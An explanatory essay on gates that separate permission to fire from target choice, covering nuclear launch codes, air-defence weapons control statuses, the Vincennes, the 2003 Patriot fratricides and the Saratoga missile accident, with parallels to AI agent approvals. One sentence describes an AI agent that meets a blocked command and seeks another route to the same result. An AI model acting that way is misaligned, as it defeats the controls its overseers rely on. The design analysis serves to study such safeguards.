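# Separating the authority to arm from the choice of action in weapons and AI agents

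## What does it mean to separate permission to act from the choice of action?

In some dangerous systems, the person or program that chooses an action cannot grant the permission that makes it possible. An American Minuteman III crew can retarget its nuclear missiles from its console, as Jackson notes in *Ensuring accuracy*. But the crew cannot launch one until a code arrives from outside, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook on nuclear weapons. Air-defence units separate permission from choice in a related way, as do some AI agents, programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks.

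A few terms recur in all these settings. Action selection means choosing what to do and what to do it to, such as which target to strike, which command to run or which payment to make. Arming authority is the power to make a class of consequential actions possible, held separately from the power to choose among them. Authorization is the use of arming authority, such as by sending a code, signing a form or clicking a button. Execution means carrying out the chosen action. A gate is any mechanism or rule that blocks an action until a separate permission arrives.

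The missile crew is a slightly imperfect example because its members do not really decide whom to attack. The President chooses from options that the military keeps ready, as the political scientist Feaver (2017) explained in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a Senate committee. The crew has the physical means to carry out the attack. The historian Wellerstein (2019) describes the norm behind this arrangement in *NC3 Decision Making* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). Under this norm, using a nuclear weapon is a political decision, and physical access to the weapon gives nobody the right to make it. With an AI agent, the program does much of the choosing, and a person or separate software holds the permission.

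### Where a gate can sit

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over from a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and action, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, paying a company's bills involves collecting the invoices, working out which are due, choosing one to pay and sending the money. The company might automate the first two steps and have a clerk choose which bill to pay, or automate everything except sending the money.

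Permission is a condition on moving from one of the four functions to the next, so a gate can sit between any two consecutive functions. The company could withhold its bank statements from the program, restrict it to a list of known suppliers, or hold every payment until a manager signs. A gate can also sit within the last function. According to the Department of Defense, the arming circuit of a nuclear weapon may contain a sensor that keeps the circuit from working until the weapon has gone through the accelerations of a real flight. The weapon can therefore pass one gate at launch and still have to pass another in the air.

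Permission is usually required between selecting an action and implementing it, because by then there is a specific action to approve. But this is rather late, because the approver relies on information from the first two stages. If the program has misread an invoice, the manager who signs is probably looking at the same wrong figure. Engineers call this a common-cause error, a mistake that defeats several checks at once because they share a source.

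The four stages can show where a gate is, but they shouldn't be used to predict how well the person at the gate will do, which is an empirical question. In a later exchange about models of this kind, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a critic that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often disagree with what people observe in real life.

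### Separation of privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, separation of privilege, is the general form of separating permission to act from the choice of action. Saltzer and Schroeder write that, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is "more robust and flexible" than a lock that needs one. The lock's owner can then give the keys to different people, programs or organizations, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and a system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people each give the correct command.

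Splitting arming authority from action selection is a special case of separation of privilege, in which one key is the choice of action and the other is the permission to act. A crew that waits for a code is an example. Separation of privilege also covers two people who must both give the correct command, but they do the same job rather than one choosing and the other permitting.

A second person doing the same job and a separate holder of arming authority catch different mistakes. The second person may notice a slip by the first. The holder of arming authority may know nothing about the particular target and still be right to withhold permission, because no target should be fired on that day.

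### Kinds of gate

Someone passes a mode gate once, which opens a period or state in which many consequential actions are possible. An action gate requires new permission for each action. The Minuteman procedure has elements of both. In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese quotes an Air Force code controller who compares enabling the missile to cocking a single-action pistol. Launching the missile then requires a vote by the crews. An AI agent that stops for approval before every command is behind an action gate. If its user turns approvals off for the afternoon, the agent has passed a mode gate.

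Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, gives a reason to be wary of mode gates. It requires a check of authority on every access to every object, and they wanted designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A mode gate relies on a remembered check, which is a problem if circumstances change while the mode is still open. They describe an owner who revokes a user's access to a file while the user is working on it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may be severely disruptive. An action gate mostly avoids this problem, but it requires a decision every time, and people probably won't read the hundredth request as carefully as the first.

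Gates also differ in whether they guard against accidents, as safety devices do, or against adversaries, as security devices do. American nuclear weapons have both. The Department of Defense describes a safety switch called a stronglink, which keeps electrical energy away from the firing system. It responds to one pattern of long and short pulses and locks up if it receives any other. Engineers check that the pattern is unlike anything lightning or static electricity could produce, but it doesn't need to be secret to prevent accidents. A permissive action link is a security device that prevents arming until someone enters the right code, so its value depends entirely on who knows the code.

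Engineers can design safety devices to meet a stated probability of failure. The Department of Defense limits the chance of premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, to at most one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In a crash, fire or similar accident, the limit is one in a million per event before the weapon receives the enabling signals. Independent barriers make these limits achievable. If two barriers each fail in one accident out of a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail in one accident out of a million.

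The multiplication isn't valid against an adversary, since someone who has learned how to beat the first barrier may well know how to beat the second. Saltzer and Schroeder use four-letter passwords to show that a large number of possibilities can offer little protection. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 such passwords, which is a lot to type by hand, but a computer that tries a million per second can try them all in under half a second. Attackers often wait for a hardware failure or search for a programming error instead of guessing, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long that takes.

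They also warned that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, which is roughly the position of an AI agent. Safety devices may be enough for an agent that causes accidents by misreading its instructions. But if an agent meets a blocked command and tries another route to the same result, designers have to treat it as an adversary, whatever the cause of the behaviour.

The last distinction is between a technical lock and a rule that people are told to follow. Removing an agent's access rights to a database is a lock, while telling the agent to leave the database alone is a rule. Feaver ranks rules above locks. In nuclear command, he told the senators, hardware is "trumped by software, and software is trumped by wetware". By software he means rules and procedures, such as those that settle who has the codes, and by wetware he means people. A coded lock does nothing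 if the rules give everyone the code. Rules, in turn, do nothing if people find them unworkable. Feaver reports that official reviews found bureaucracies using "work-arounds" to get past cumbersome procedures, with effects that their superiors did not properly understand. Tighter control from above increases the incentive to do this.

Rules can also make a person judge whether access is needed, which locks can't do. Saltzer and Schroeder call a rule that someone must follow before getting access a "prescript", and they see its merit in prompting that judgment. In practice, designers combine rules and locks. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) counts design features, operational procedures, security and safety rules together as the means of control.

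### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President orders it, and must never detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense reports that insiders call this the "always/never rule". Feaver calls it a dilemma, because measures that help meet one requirement tend to undermine the other. If a government lets lower commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority, an enemy cannot disarm it by killing its leaders, but someone confused in battle is more likely to fire without authorization. Keeping every weapon locked until the leaders authorize its use reduces that risk, but lets an enemy disarm the government by killing them.

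A gate can only remove possible actions. It never makes a weapon more likely to fire on a genuine order, so adding one makes the "always" requirement harder to meet unless the designer compensates elsewhere.

Suppose each key-holder independently has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly turning the key, and a 1 in 100 chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing when the order is genuine. Requiring two keys instead of one cuts the chance of a wrongful release from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but raises the chance that a genuine order fails from 1 in 100 to 1 − 0.99², or about 1 in 50. If either of two keys is enough, the chance of a wrongful release is about 1 in 50 and the chance that a genuine order fails is 1 in 10,000.

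Requiring any two keys out of three partly avoids the trade-off between always and never, because both chances fall to about 3 in 10,000. Wiese reports that the Minuteman force uses a related scheme, in which a launch takes votes from two crews, and several crews together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. Such schemes need extra people and equipment, and the arithmetic holds only if the key-holders' errors are independent. If all three officers believe the same false radar report, requiring two keys gives no more protection than requiring one.

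How much "always" to give up for "never" depends on how much harm a delay would do, and specialists disagree about that even for nuclear weapons. The usual case for leaving the decision with one person, as Wellerstein sets it out, is that a crisis may leave only minutes to decide, and that an enemy who knows two officials must agree may hope to paralyse the system by eliminating one of them. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, thinks much of this reasoning is left over from the Cold War. He would assume that a response to a surprise nuclear attack could reasonably wait many hours, and would put more weight on control and on avoiding accidents. Feaver thinks there is no single best balance and that it has to change with circumstances.

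The consequences of wrongly refusing permission can be quite different outside nuclear deterrence. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a computer system refuse access by default, because a faulty mechanism of this kind tends to refuse access, which is safe and quickly noticed. That seems right for most files and payments. But a missile force is meant to be usable after an attack, so a wrongful refusal is one of the two disasters its designers are trying to prevent. An air-defence battery with an enemy bomber overhead is in much the same position.

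### Three tests for a gate

It is possible to compare a missile silo with a piece of office software by putting the same three questions to each.

The first question is who has the authority to grant permission. For the Minuteman crew, it is someone outside the launch centre, and ultimately the President. The President needs no one else's permission. Wellerstein cites Air Force doctrine that gives the office sole authority over nuclear use, so the same person makes the choice and authorises it. Davis would change that for first use of nuclear weapons by requiring the assent of an independent authority, such as the Secretary of Defense or congressional leaders. It also matters who can give authority to others. Saltzer and Schroeder use the example of finding out whether someone named O'Hara could get access to file X. Someone has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change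 the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

It also matters whether the key permits one action or a whole mode, for how long, and against what. An enabling code unlocks a nuclear weapon, while an authorization message orders its use, so a crew with only the code may prepare the weapon but not use it. A manager's signature on a payment gives little control if someone can change the amount afterwards.

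A design document is weak evidence that the chooser cannot act without permission. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose computer systems, and that in every case users could write programs that reached information they had no permission to see. Some systems of that period were designed with security as an important goal, and they also had flaws that let users bypass the controls.

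## How do "weapons tight" and "weapons free" separate permission to fire from the choice of target?

An air-defence crew usually has everything it needs to fire, including a radar picture, loaded launchers and working controls, so its commanders restrain it mainly through orders. The broadest is the weapons control status, a standing order that sets how sure a unit must be of a target's identity before it may fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a doctrine manual for all the American armed services, defines three levels.

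Under weapons hold, the most restrictive level, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority. Under weapons tight, the normal level, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at any target that it has not positively identified as friendly. A unit that cannot identify an aircraft must therefore leave it alone under weapons tight, but may shoot it down under weapons free.

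Self-defence is an exception at every level. According to the Joint Chiefs, unit commanders always have the right and duty to respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so they needn't wait for the other side to shoot. The Joint Chiefs count the defence of other American forces nearby as self-defence. But according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, whether the exception covers the defence of others depends on the instructions for the operation.

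### Four tracks under three statuses

Suppose a missile battery is tracking four aircraft on radar. It has confirmed that the first is hostile and the third is friendly, but it cannot identify the second or the fourth. The fourth is attacking the battery, and the others are not threatening anyone. The battery may decide for itself when to engage, and nobody has given it an order about any particular aircraft. The table shows whether it may fire.

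| Track | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed hostile | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unidentified | No | No | Yes |
| Confirmed friendly | No | No | No |
| Unidentified but attacking | Yes, in self-defence | Yes, in self-defence | Yes |

Each relaxation of the status changes one row. Going from hold to tight exposes the confirmed hostile, and going from tight to free exposes the unidentified aircraft. The bottom row is the same throughout, so no status protects an aircraft that the battery wrongly believes is attacking it. (There is a further exception for missiles. Under tight or free, a unit that a missile directly threatens may normally shoot it down, whoever launched it.)

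The effect of changing from weapons tight to weapons free depends on how many friendly aircraft and attackers are present. Suppose a crew correctly identifies 90% of the friendly aircraft it sees, fails to identify 9% and mistakes 1% for hostile. It correctly identifies 70% of attackers, fails to identify 28% and mistakes 2% for friendly. If 100 friendly aircraft and 10 attackers fly past, weapons tight permits shots at 7 attackers and 1 friendly aircraft, while weapons free permits shots at about 10 of each. The change exposes about three more attackers and nine more friendly aircraft. With 100 attackers and 10 friendly aircraft, the same change exposes 28 more attackers and about one more friendly aircraft, which a commander under heavy attack might well accept.

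This is presumably why commanders don't have to choose one status for a whole theatre of war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow them to set different statuses at the same time for different weapons, for different areas, and for aircraft and ballistic missiles. For example, a commander can declare a weapons free zone around important government buildings while the surrounding area stays at tight or hold.

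### Who sets the status, and who decides to fire

The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, appoints an area air defence commander. That officer sets the weapons control status and can delegate that power to regional or sector commanders, and from there to the tactical level. Headquarters generally announce the status by voice and text chat rather than over the data links that connect the units' computers. The crew therefore has to hear the status, remember it and apply it.

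In doctrine, engagement authority is the separate power to decide whether to use weapons against a particular threat. It starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to the area air defence commander, and it can be delegated as far down as a single fire unit. The level depends on the target. Short-range units at the lowest level may hold it for drones and cruise missiles, which leave little time to ask for permission, while a sector commander or someone higher normally keeps it for enemy aircraft. For the ground-based interceptors that defend the United States itself against ballistic missiles, permission to engage originates with the President.

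A separate permission, commit authority, covers preparing to fire. An officer who has it can send a fighter to intercept an aircraft or tell a battery to track and target it, but needs engagement authority to fire. The Joint Chiefs treat the decision to engage as separate even when one unit holds both authorities. A commander may delegate commit authority and keep engagement authority so that a junior command doesn't escalate a conflict by accident.

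For some ground-based and ship-based systems, these arrangements result in one of three modes of control. Under centralized control, the fire unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track, and this requirement is an action gate. Under decentralized control, headquarters watches and intervenes only when necessary, for example to stop two units from firing at the same aircraft. The weapons control status then works as a mode gate, because one announcement covers every shot until the next.

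The third mode, autonomous operation, begins when a unit loses all communication with its headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for firing, under the last status and instructions received. The commander is relying on a remembered check, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. A battery that loses its radio under weapons free won't learn that headquarters has returned to weapons tight. But if batteries had to stop firing whenever their radios failed, an enemy could stop them from firing by jamming the radios.

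Permission and choice become less separate as engagement authority moves down the chain of command. The Joint Chiefs want a control centre to keep that authority if it can manage the battle adequately, but for ballistic missiles they recommend delegating it to the lowest practical level because there is so little time. The U.S. Air Force recommends the lowest practical level for air-defence authorities in general, within existing rules and plans. Once the launcher crew has engagement authority, the weapons control status is one of the few restraints that others can still adjust during the battle.

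### Other orders that resemble the status

Rules of engagement are directives on when forces may start or continue fighting, and the weapons control status applies only within them. The current rules and identification criteria define "hostile" and "friendly." The rules can also forbid a shot that the status would allow, such as one across an international border. Some such limits are necessary because the definition of weapons free, read literally, allows a crew to fire on an airliner it has correctly identified as neutral.

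Air defence warning conditions forecast whether an attack is improbable (white), probable (yellow), or imminent or under way (red). A regional commander may issue a higher warning than the one for the whole force, but not a lower one. A new warning is a reason to consider changing the weapons control status, but the Joint Chiefs say it shouldn't automatically trigger any specific action. A battery can therefore be at red and weapons tight, in which case it expects an attack at any moment, but an aircraft being unidentified is still not enough reason to fire at it.

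Fire control orders apply at the moment of firing. "Engage" directs or authorizes a unit to fire on a designated target. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence against that target, though the crew may keep tracking it and missiles already in the air may continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, keep missiles already in flight from reaching the target. Hold fire is easy to confuse with weapons hold, a standing status that may last for days. When headquarters orders a unit at weapons hold to engage a certain aircraft, headquarters both chooses the target and gives permission to fire, and the unit only carries out the order.

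### How certain is "identified"?

The status sets a standard of identification, but in most cases the unit still picks the target and often supplies the evidence that the target meets the standard. That evidence can be quite weak. Positive identification relies on evidence such as sight, electronic emissions or the reply of an aircraft's transponder. Procedural identification relies on whether the aircraft follows the airspace rules, such as flying in the right corridor at the right height. If it breaks those rules and nobody has positively identified it, a crew may assume it is hostile.

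The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a commander facing many simultaneous attacks may have to use the weaker identification methods and risk hitting friendly aircraft, so that no attacker gets through. Some systems, including Aegis warships and the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003, can also assign identities automatically. This saves time when the sky is crowded, but the Joint Chiefs warn that it can lead to friendly fire or attacks on civilians.

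How strict weapons tight is depends on what counts as hostile that day. Even under a loose definition, a friendly aircraft is in danger only if someone wrongly concludes that it is hostile. Under weapons free, it is in danger if no one identifies it, which could happen because of a broken transponder.

### An order and a firing key

The weapons control status is a rule, but a warship can also have a physical inhibit, such as a switch that disconnects the firing circuit. The American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, had both orders and a firing key when it shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing everyone on board.

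The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an operator picked up a military identification signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground there, and attributed it to the airliner. The crew then came to believe that the aircraft was descending towards them. Cox traces this mistake to a track number that the computer had reassigned to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing the whole time, and the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), could not satisfactorily explain the reports of a descent.

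A stricter weapons control status would probably not have saved the airliner. American forces had imposed a "missiles tight" zone earlier that morning and lifted it eight minutes later, but the captain fired because he believed his ship was under threat, and every status permits self-defence. The misidentification may not have been decisive either. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued in his endorsement of the inquiry that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If so, the crew was giving an unknown aircraft about as little benefit of the doubt as it would get under weapons free.

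Asking a higher authority didn't help much. The crew of the *Vincennes* reported an F-14 at 28 nautical miles and asked the task force commander whether he agreed with their plan to engage at 20 unless it turned away. He told them to warn the aircraft first. Department of Defense investigators found that he had no time to verify the crew's report, so his view of the target rested on their mistake. The captain of the nearby frigate *Sides*, whose opinion was more independent, had judged the aircraft to be an airliner, according to Cox, but he assumed that the *Vincennes* crew had better information and kept his assessment to himself.

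The controls on the *Vincennes* did divide the steps needed to fire between two operators. In the last two minutes, the operator managing the missiles pressed a button more than twenty times to request a guidance radar for the target. The system rejected the requests because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorization on his own console. He had been pressing "engage" without first selecting a weapon.

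At 06:54:05 Greenwich time, someone on board turned the firing key. Three seconds later the coordinator selected the missile correctly. The missile operator asked him to confirm the order aloud and pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The first missile left the launcher at 06:54:22.

The sequence is consistent with a key that blocks a launch until someone turns it. Such a key could stop an operator who presses the wrong button or wants to fire without the captain's consent, but it couldn't correct what the captain believed about the target. The inquiry also gives 06:54:05 as the time of his firing order, so whoever turned the key was apparently carrying out his decision, with no reason to question it.

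The working close-in gun on the *Vincennes*, a last defence against missiles, shows a cleaner separation. The crew had left it in automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" switched on, so it could presumably pick out a target by itself but could not shoot until a person released it.

The ship's own crew controlled both of these inhibits on board. The captain's superiors had nothing like the Minuteman code to withhold, only their consent, which he didn't need in self-defence.

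## How did an order to get ready become an order to fire?

The Patriot is the U.S. Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and, eleven days later, a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew in all. After the first loss, commanders added an authorization that a battery needed before it could fire. On 2 April, the day of the second loss, an officer gave that authorization without meaning to permit a shot.

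### Semi-automatic and automatic

A Patriot battery can run in two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the system in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps find and classify targets, but nothing fires until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

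So if the operator is distracted, a real attacker may get through in semi-automatic mode, while a mistaken shot goes ahead in automatic mode.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misclassify objects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because shooting down Iraqi Scud missiles was too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but none were hit, and he thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent.

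A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that by 2003 the batteries' only job was to stop ballistic missiles and defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they destroyed two because the system reported a missile in each case.

### The Tornado

On 22 March two Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second jet descended towards its base, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. The battery's crew launched a missile in self-defence, which every weapons control status permits, and killed both airmen in the jet. This account comes from *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire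 Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis that summarizes the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry.

People decided to fire this missile, but they had about a minute and almost no independent evidence. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because the Army uses Patriot worldwide against many types of missile. One criterion was the lack of a reply to the radio query. The Tornado's failure to reply could therefore help produce the wrong classification and then seem to confirm it, a common-cause error.

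The RAF board deduced that the jet's transponder had failed, probably through a power fault that gave the crew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. Because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the battery could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery, and it couldn't see the wider air picture.

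The board found no fault with the soldiers. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had not covered false alarms. The board also thought the computer might have reclassified the track if the soldiers had waited.

### A second look

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode, but it couldn't engage anything until at least one launcher returned to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before a shot. This was reasonable, since a short delay might have saved the Tornado. They could have switched to semi-automatic mode, but that would have made it harder to hit ballistic missiles in time. Standby seemed to keep the speed of automatic mode while requiring a person to act before the system could fire.

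On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries below him, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know the batteries were in that mode or forgot what it implied.

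The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by hitting it. While searching for the ballistic missile, it found the F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

### Why the standby gate failed

In automatic mode, a launch followed as soon as there was both a ready launcher and a track that the computer had classified as a threat, whichever came first. Readying a launcher while such a track was waiting therefore set off a launch.

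The table shows what a battery would do about a track that its computer had already accepted as a ballistic missile.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers brought to ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | No launch until an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch, unless an operator stops it |

The director's order moved the batteries from the left column to the right. In semi-automatic mode, that would have prepared them to fire, as he intended. Human-factors specialists call this a mode error, in which someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The crews probably understood his words, and they did exactly what he told them. But target selection had finished before he spoke, so his order met the last remaining condition for firing.

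The gate also permitted more than he intended. A second look means judging one particular track, so it calls for an action gate. Launcher status is a mode gate that doesn't specify a target, so returning the launchers to ready let them fire at whatever the computer had already chosen.

Unlike a nuclear missile crew with only an enabling code, a Patriot battery in automatic mode also couldn't get ready and then wait once a track was present. To prepare safely, the director would have had to finish his second look before readying the launchers, but he wanted to ready them while he was still deciding.

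After the launch, the only remaining control was to abort the missile. An Army board of inquiry thought the director had enough evidence by then to do so, and recommended that a general officer reprimand him for not aborting. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted. The board's standard seems demanding, because the director had just learned that his order to prepare had fired a missile, and his displays had shown the target as a ballistic missile.

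The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like standby, it prevents automatic launches, but an operator must explicitly consent to engaging each track. This puts an action gate after target selection, and the operator who consents knows that a launch comes next.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those nine engagements to be successes and the ninth a probable success.

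The 18% is high largely because Iraq fired so few missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. The two wrongful shots amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. If Iraq had fired 100 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, they would have been about 2% of engagements. A battery that rarely errs can still do a lot of harm when nearly everything it detects is friendly, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft on millions of occasions.

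The task force identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. The air-defence units also shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

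It isn't clear that better identification would have saved the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board wrote that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. In his 2017 account, however, the system was tracking nothing, and the aircraft happened to be in the area the interceptor searched. If that is right, even a perfect transponder on the jet might not have affected the decision to launch, but requiring consent to the shot could have.

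Hawley traces both losses to decisions made years earlier. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions, drilled them in routines and encouraged "trusting the system without question". The Army's own board of inquiry thought the crews' training was inadequate for such a lethal weapon.

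Hawley has a stake in this account, because he had argued against relying on automatic mode since 1992 and the shootdowns vindicated him. His account is also harder to check because the full reports of the Army's boards and the Defense Science Board are classified. But the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board's published summary support his main points, that crews had learned to trust the computer and had too little information to question it.

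Giving operators more control is only a partial remedy. The Tornado's loss involved an operator's decision, which was wrong because the operators had little information besides the computer's mistake. Hawley also thinks people are very bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and stepping in when it doesn't. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned his study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require. But he accepts that a large missile attack would overwhelm people who had to approve every step.

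### What it cost to take the authority away

The second shootdown led to much stricter limits on firing. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage targets, even in self-defence. A battery could fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorized the shot.

This would have been a sensible response to the Tornado's loss, since an Air Force controller was more likely than an isolated battery to know that two British jets were returning. It might not have saved the F/A-18, because a controller looking at the same false missile track, with seconds to decide, might have approved the shot.

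The rule made it harder to stop real missiles. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get outside permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the fight. Patriots did not fire again during the campaign. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how many would have got through while a battery waited for an answer. That left the "always" side of the always/never dilemma untested, so the absence of further friendly-fire losses is poor evidence that the Air Force struck the right balance.

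Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot, even though the Joint Chiefs preferred to delegate it when the target was a ballistic missile.

### A drill on the *Saratoga*

An order to prepare can lead to a launch even when no automation is involved. On the night of 1 October 1992, the American aircraft carrier *Saratoga* was taking part in a NATO exercise in the Aegean. Its officers decided at short notice to simulate a Sea Sparrow missile attack on three ships about three miles away that were playing the enemy. They did not tell the missile crew that it was a drill.

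Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, which draws on the Navy's court of inquiry, describes what followed. Shortly after 23:30 a supervisor woke the two sailors who operated the missile mount, and then the operator of the target acquisition console, who relayed all orders between the officers and the mount. At 23:53 the console operator asked permission to "arm and tune" the missiles, and the tactical action officer, who was directing the drill, granted it.

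To the sailors, "arm and tune" meant arming live missiles for a real engagement. Neither the tactical action officer nor the weapons coordinator who passed on his permission understood this. One sailor in the mount was uneasy enough to ask, "Is this the real thing?" The console operator said yes without checking with the officers. A sailor then went to the launcher, set its switches to "arm" and turned its safety plugs to "operate".

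At 00:03 the tactical action officer gave the order "free and take", which the crew also understood as an order for real combat. About a minute later a sailor pressed the fire button, and two missiles hit the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet*, killing five people, including its captain, and seriously injuring 13. Until then, the officers had thought everyone was simulating.

Members of the *Muavenet*'s crew and relatives of the dead later sued in *Aketepe v. United States* (U.S. District Court, M.D. Florida, 1996). Both sides agreed that no equipment had failed, that imprecise terminology had caused the misunderstanding, and that the Navy had no standard training for the officers concerned. The judge declined to rule on whether the Navy had been negligent, because he thought courts should not judge how the armed forces train.

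As on the day the F/A-18 was lost, someone with authority gave permission without understanding what it would allow. But the *Saratoga* had a separate stage between arming and firing, which the Patriot batteries lacked. Eleven minutes passed between the request to arm and the launch, and a sailor had to press a button at the end. Those steps didn't help because everyone at the launcher thought they were carrying out a real attack, while everyone in charge thought it was a drill. The sailors couldn't identify the ships for themselves, and their only link to the officers was the console operator, who also thought the attack was real.

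A physical lock might have stopped the launch if the officers had made sure it stayed closed. The ship had no checklist for a non-firing drill and no set procedure for checking the state of the weapons beforehand. The court of inquiry recommended a checklist, standard terminology, and equipment that would let officers veto a launch from their own stations. The veto would have helped only if they had realized a launch was coming.

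### Kuwait, 2026

On 1 March 2026, American time, three U.S. F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. The next day, U.S. Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement did not specify what weapon had hit the jets or why.

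Some early commentary assumed that automation was involved. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) used the incident to warn about AI and said a Patriot missile was the generally suspected cause, but acknowledged that nobody had explained what happened. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18, a piloted jet, was responsible. It cited three unnamed people familiar with initial reports, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The War Zone (2026), a military news site, found this account consistent with the damage to one of the aircraft but could not confirm it.

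Investigators have not published a conclusive finding. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, a list with entries as late as September 2026, cites only Central Command's March statement for the three jets. If the F/A-18 report is correct, a pilot probably fired the shots, not an automatic launcher. There is no established basis for blaming automation.

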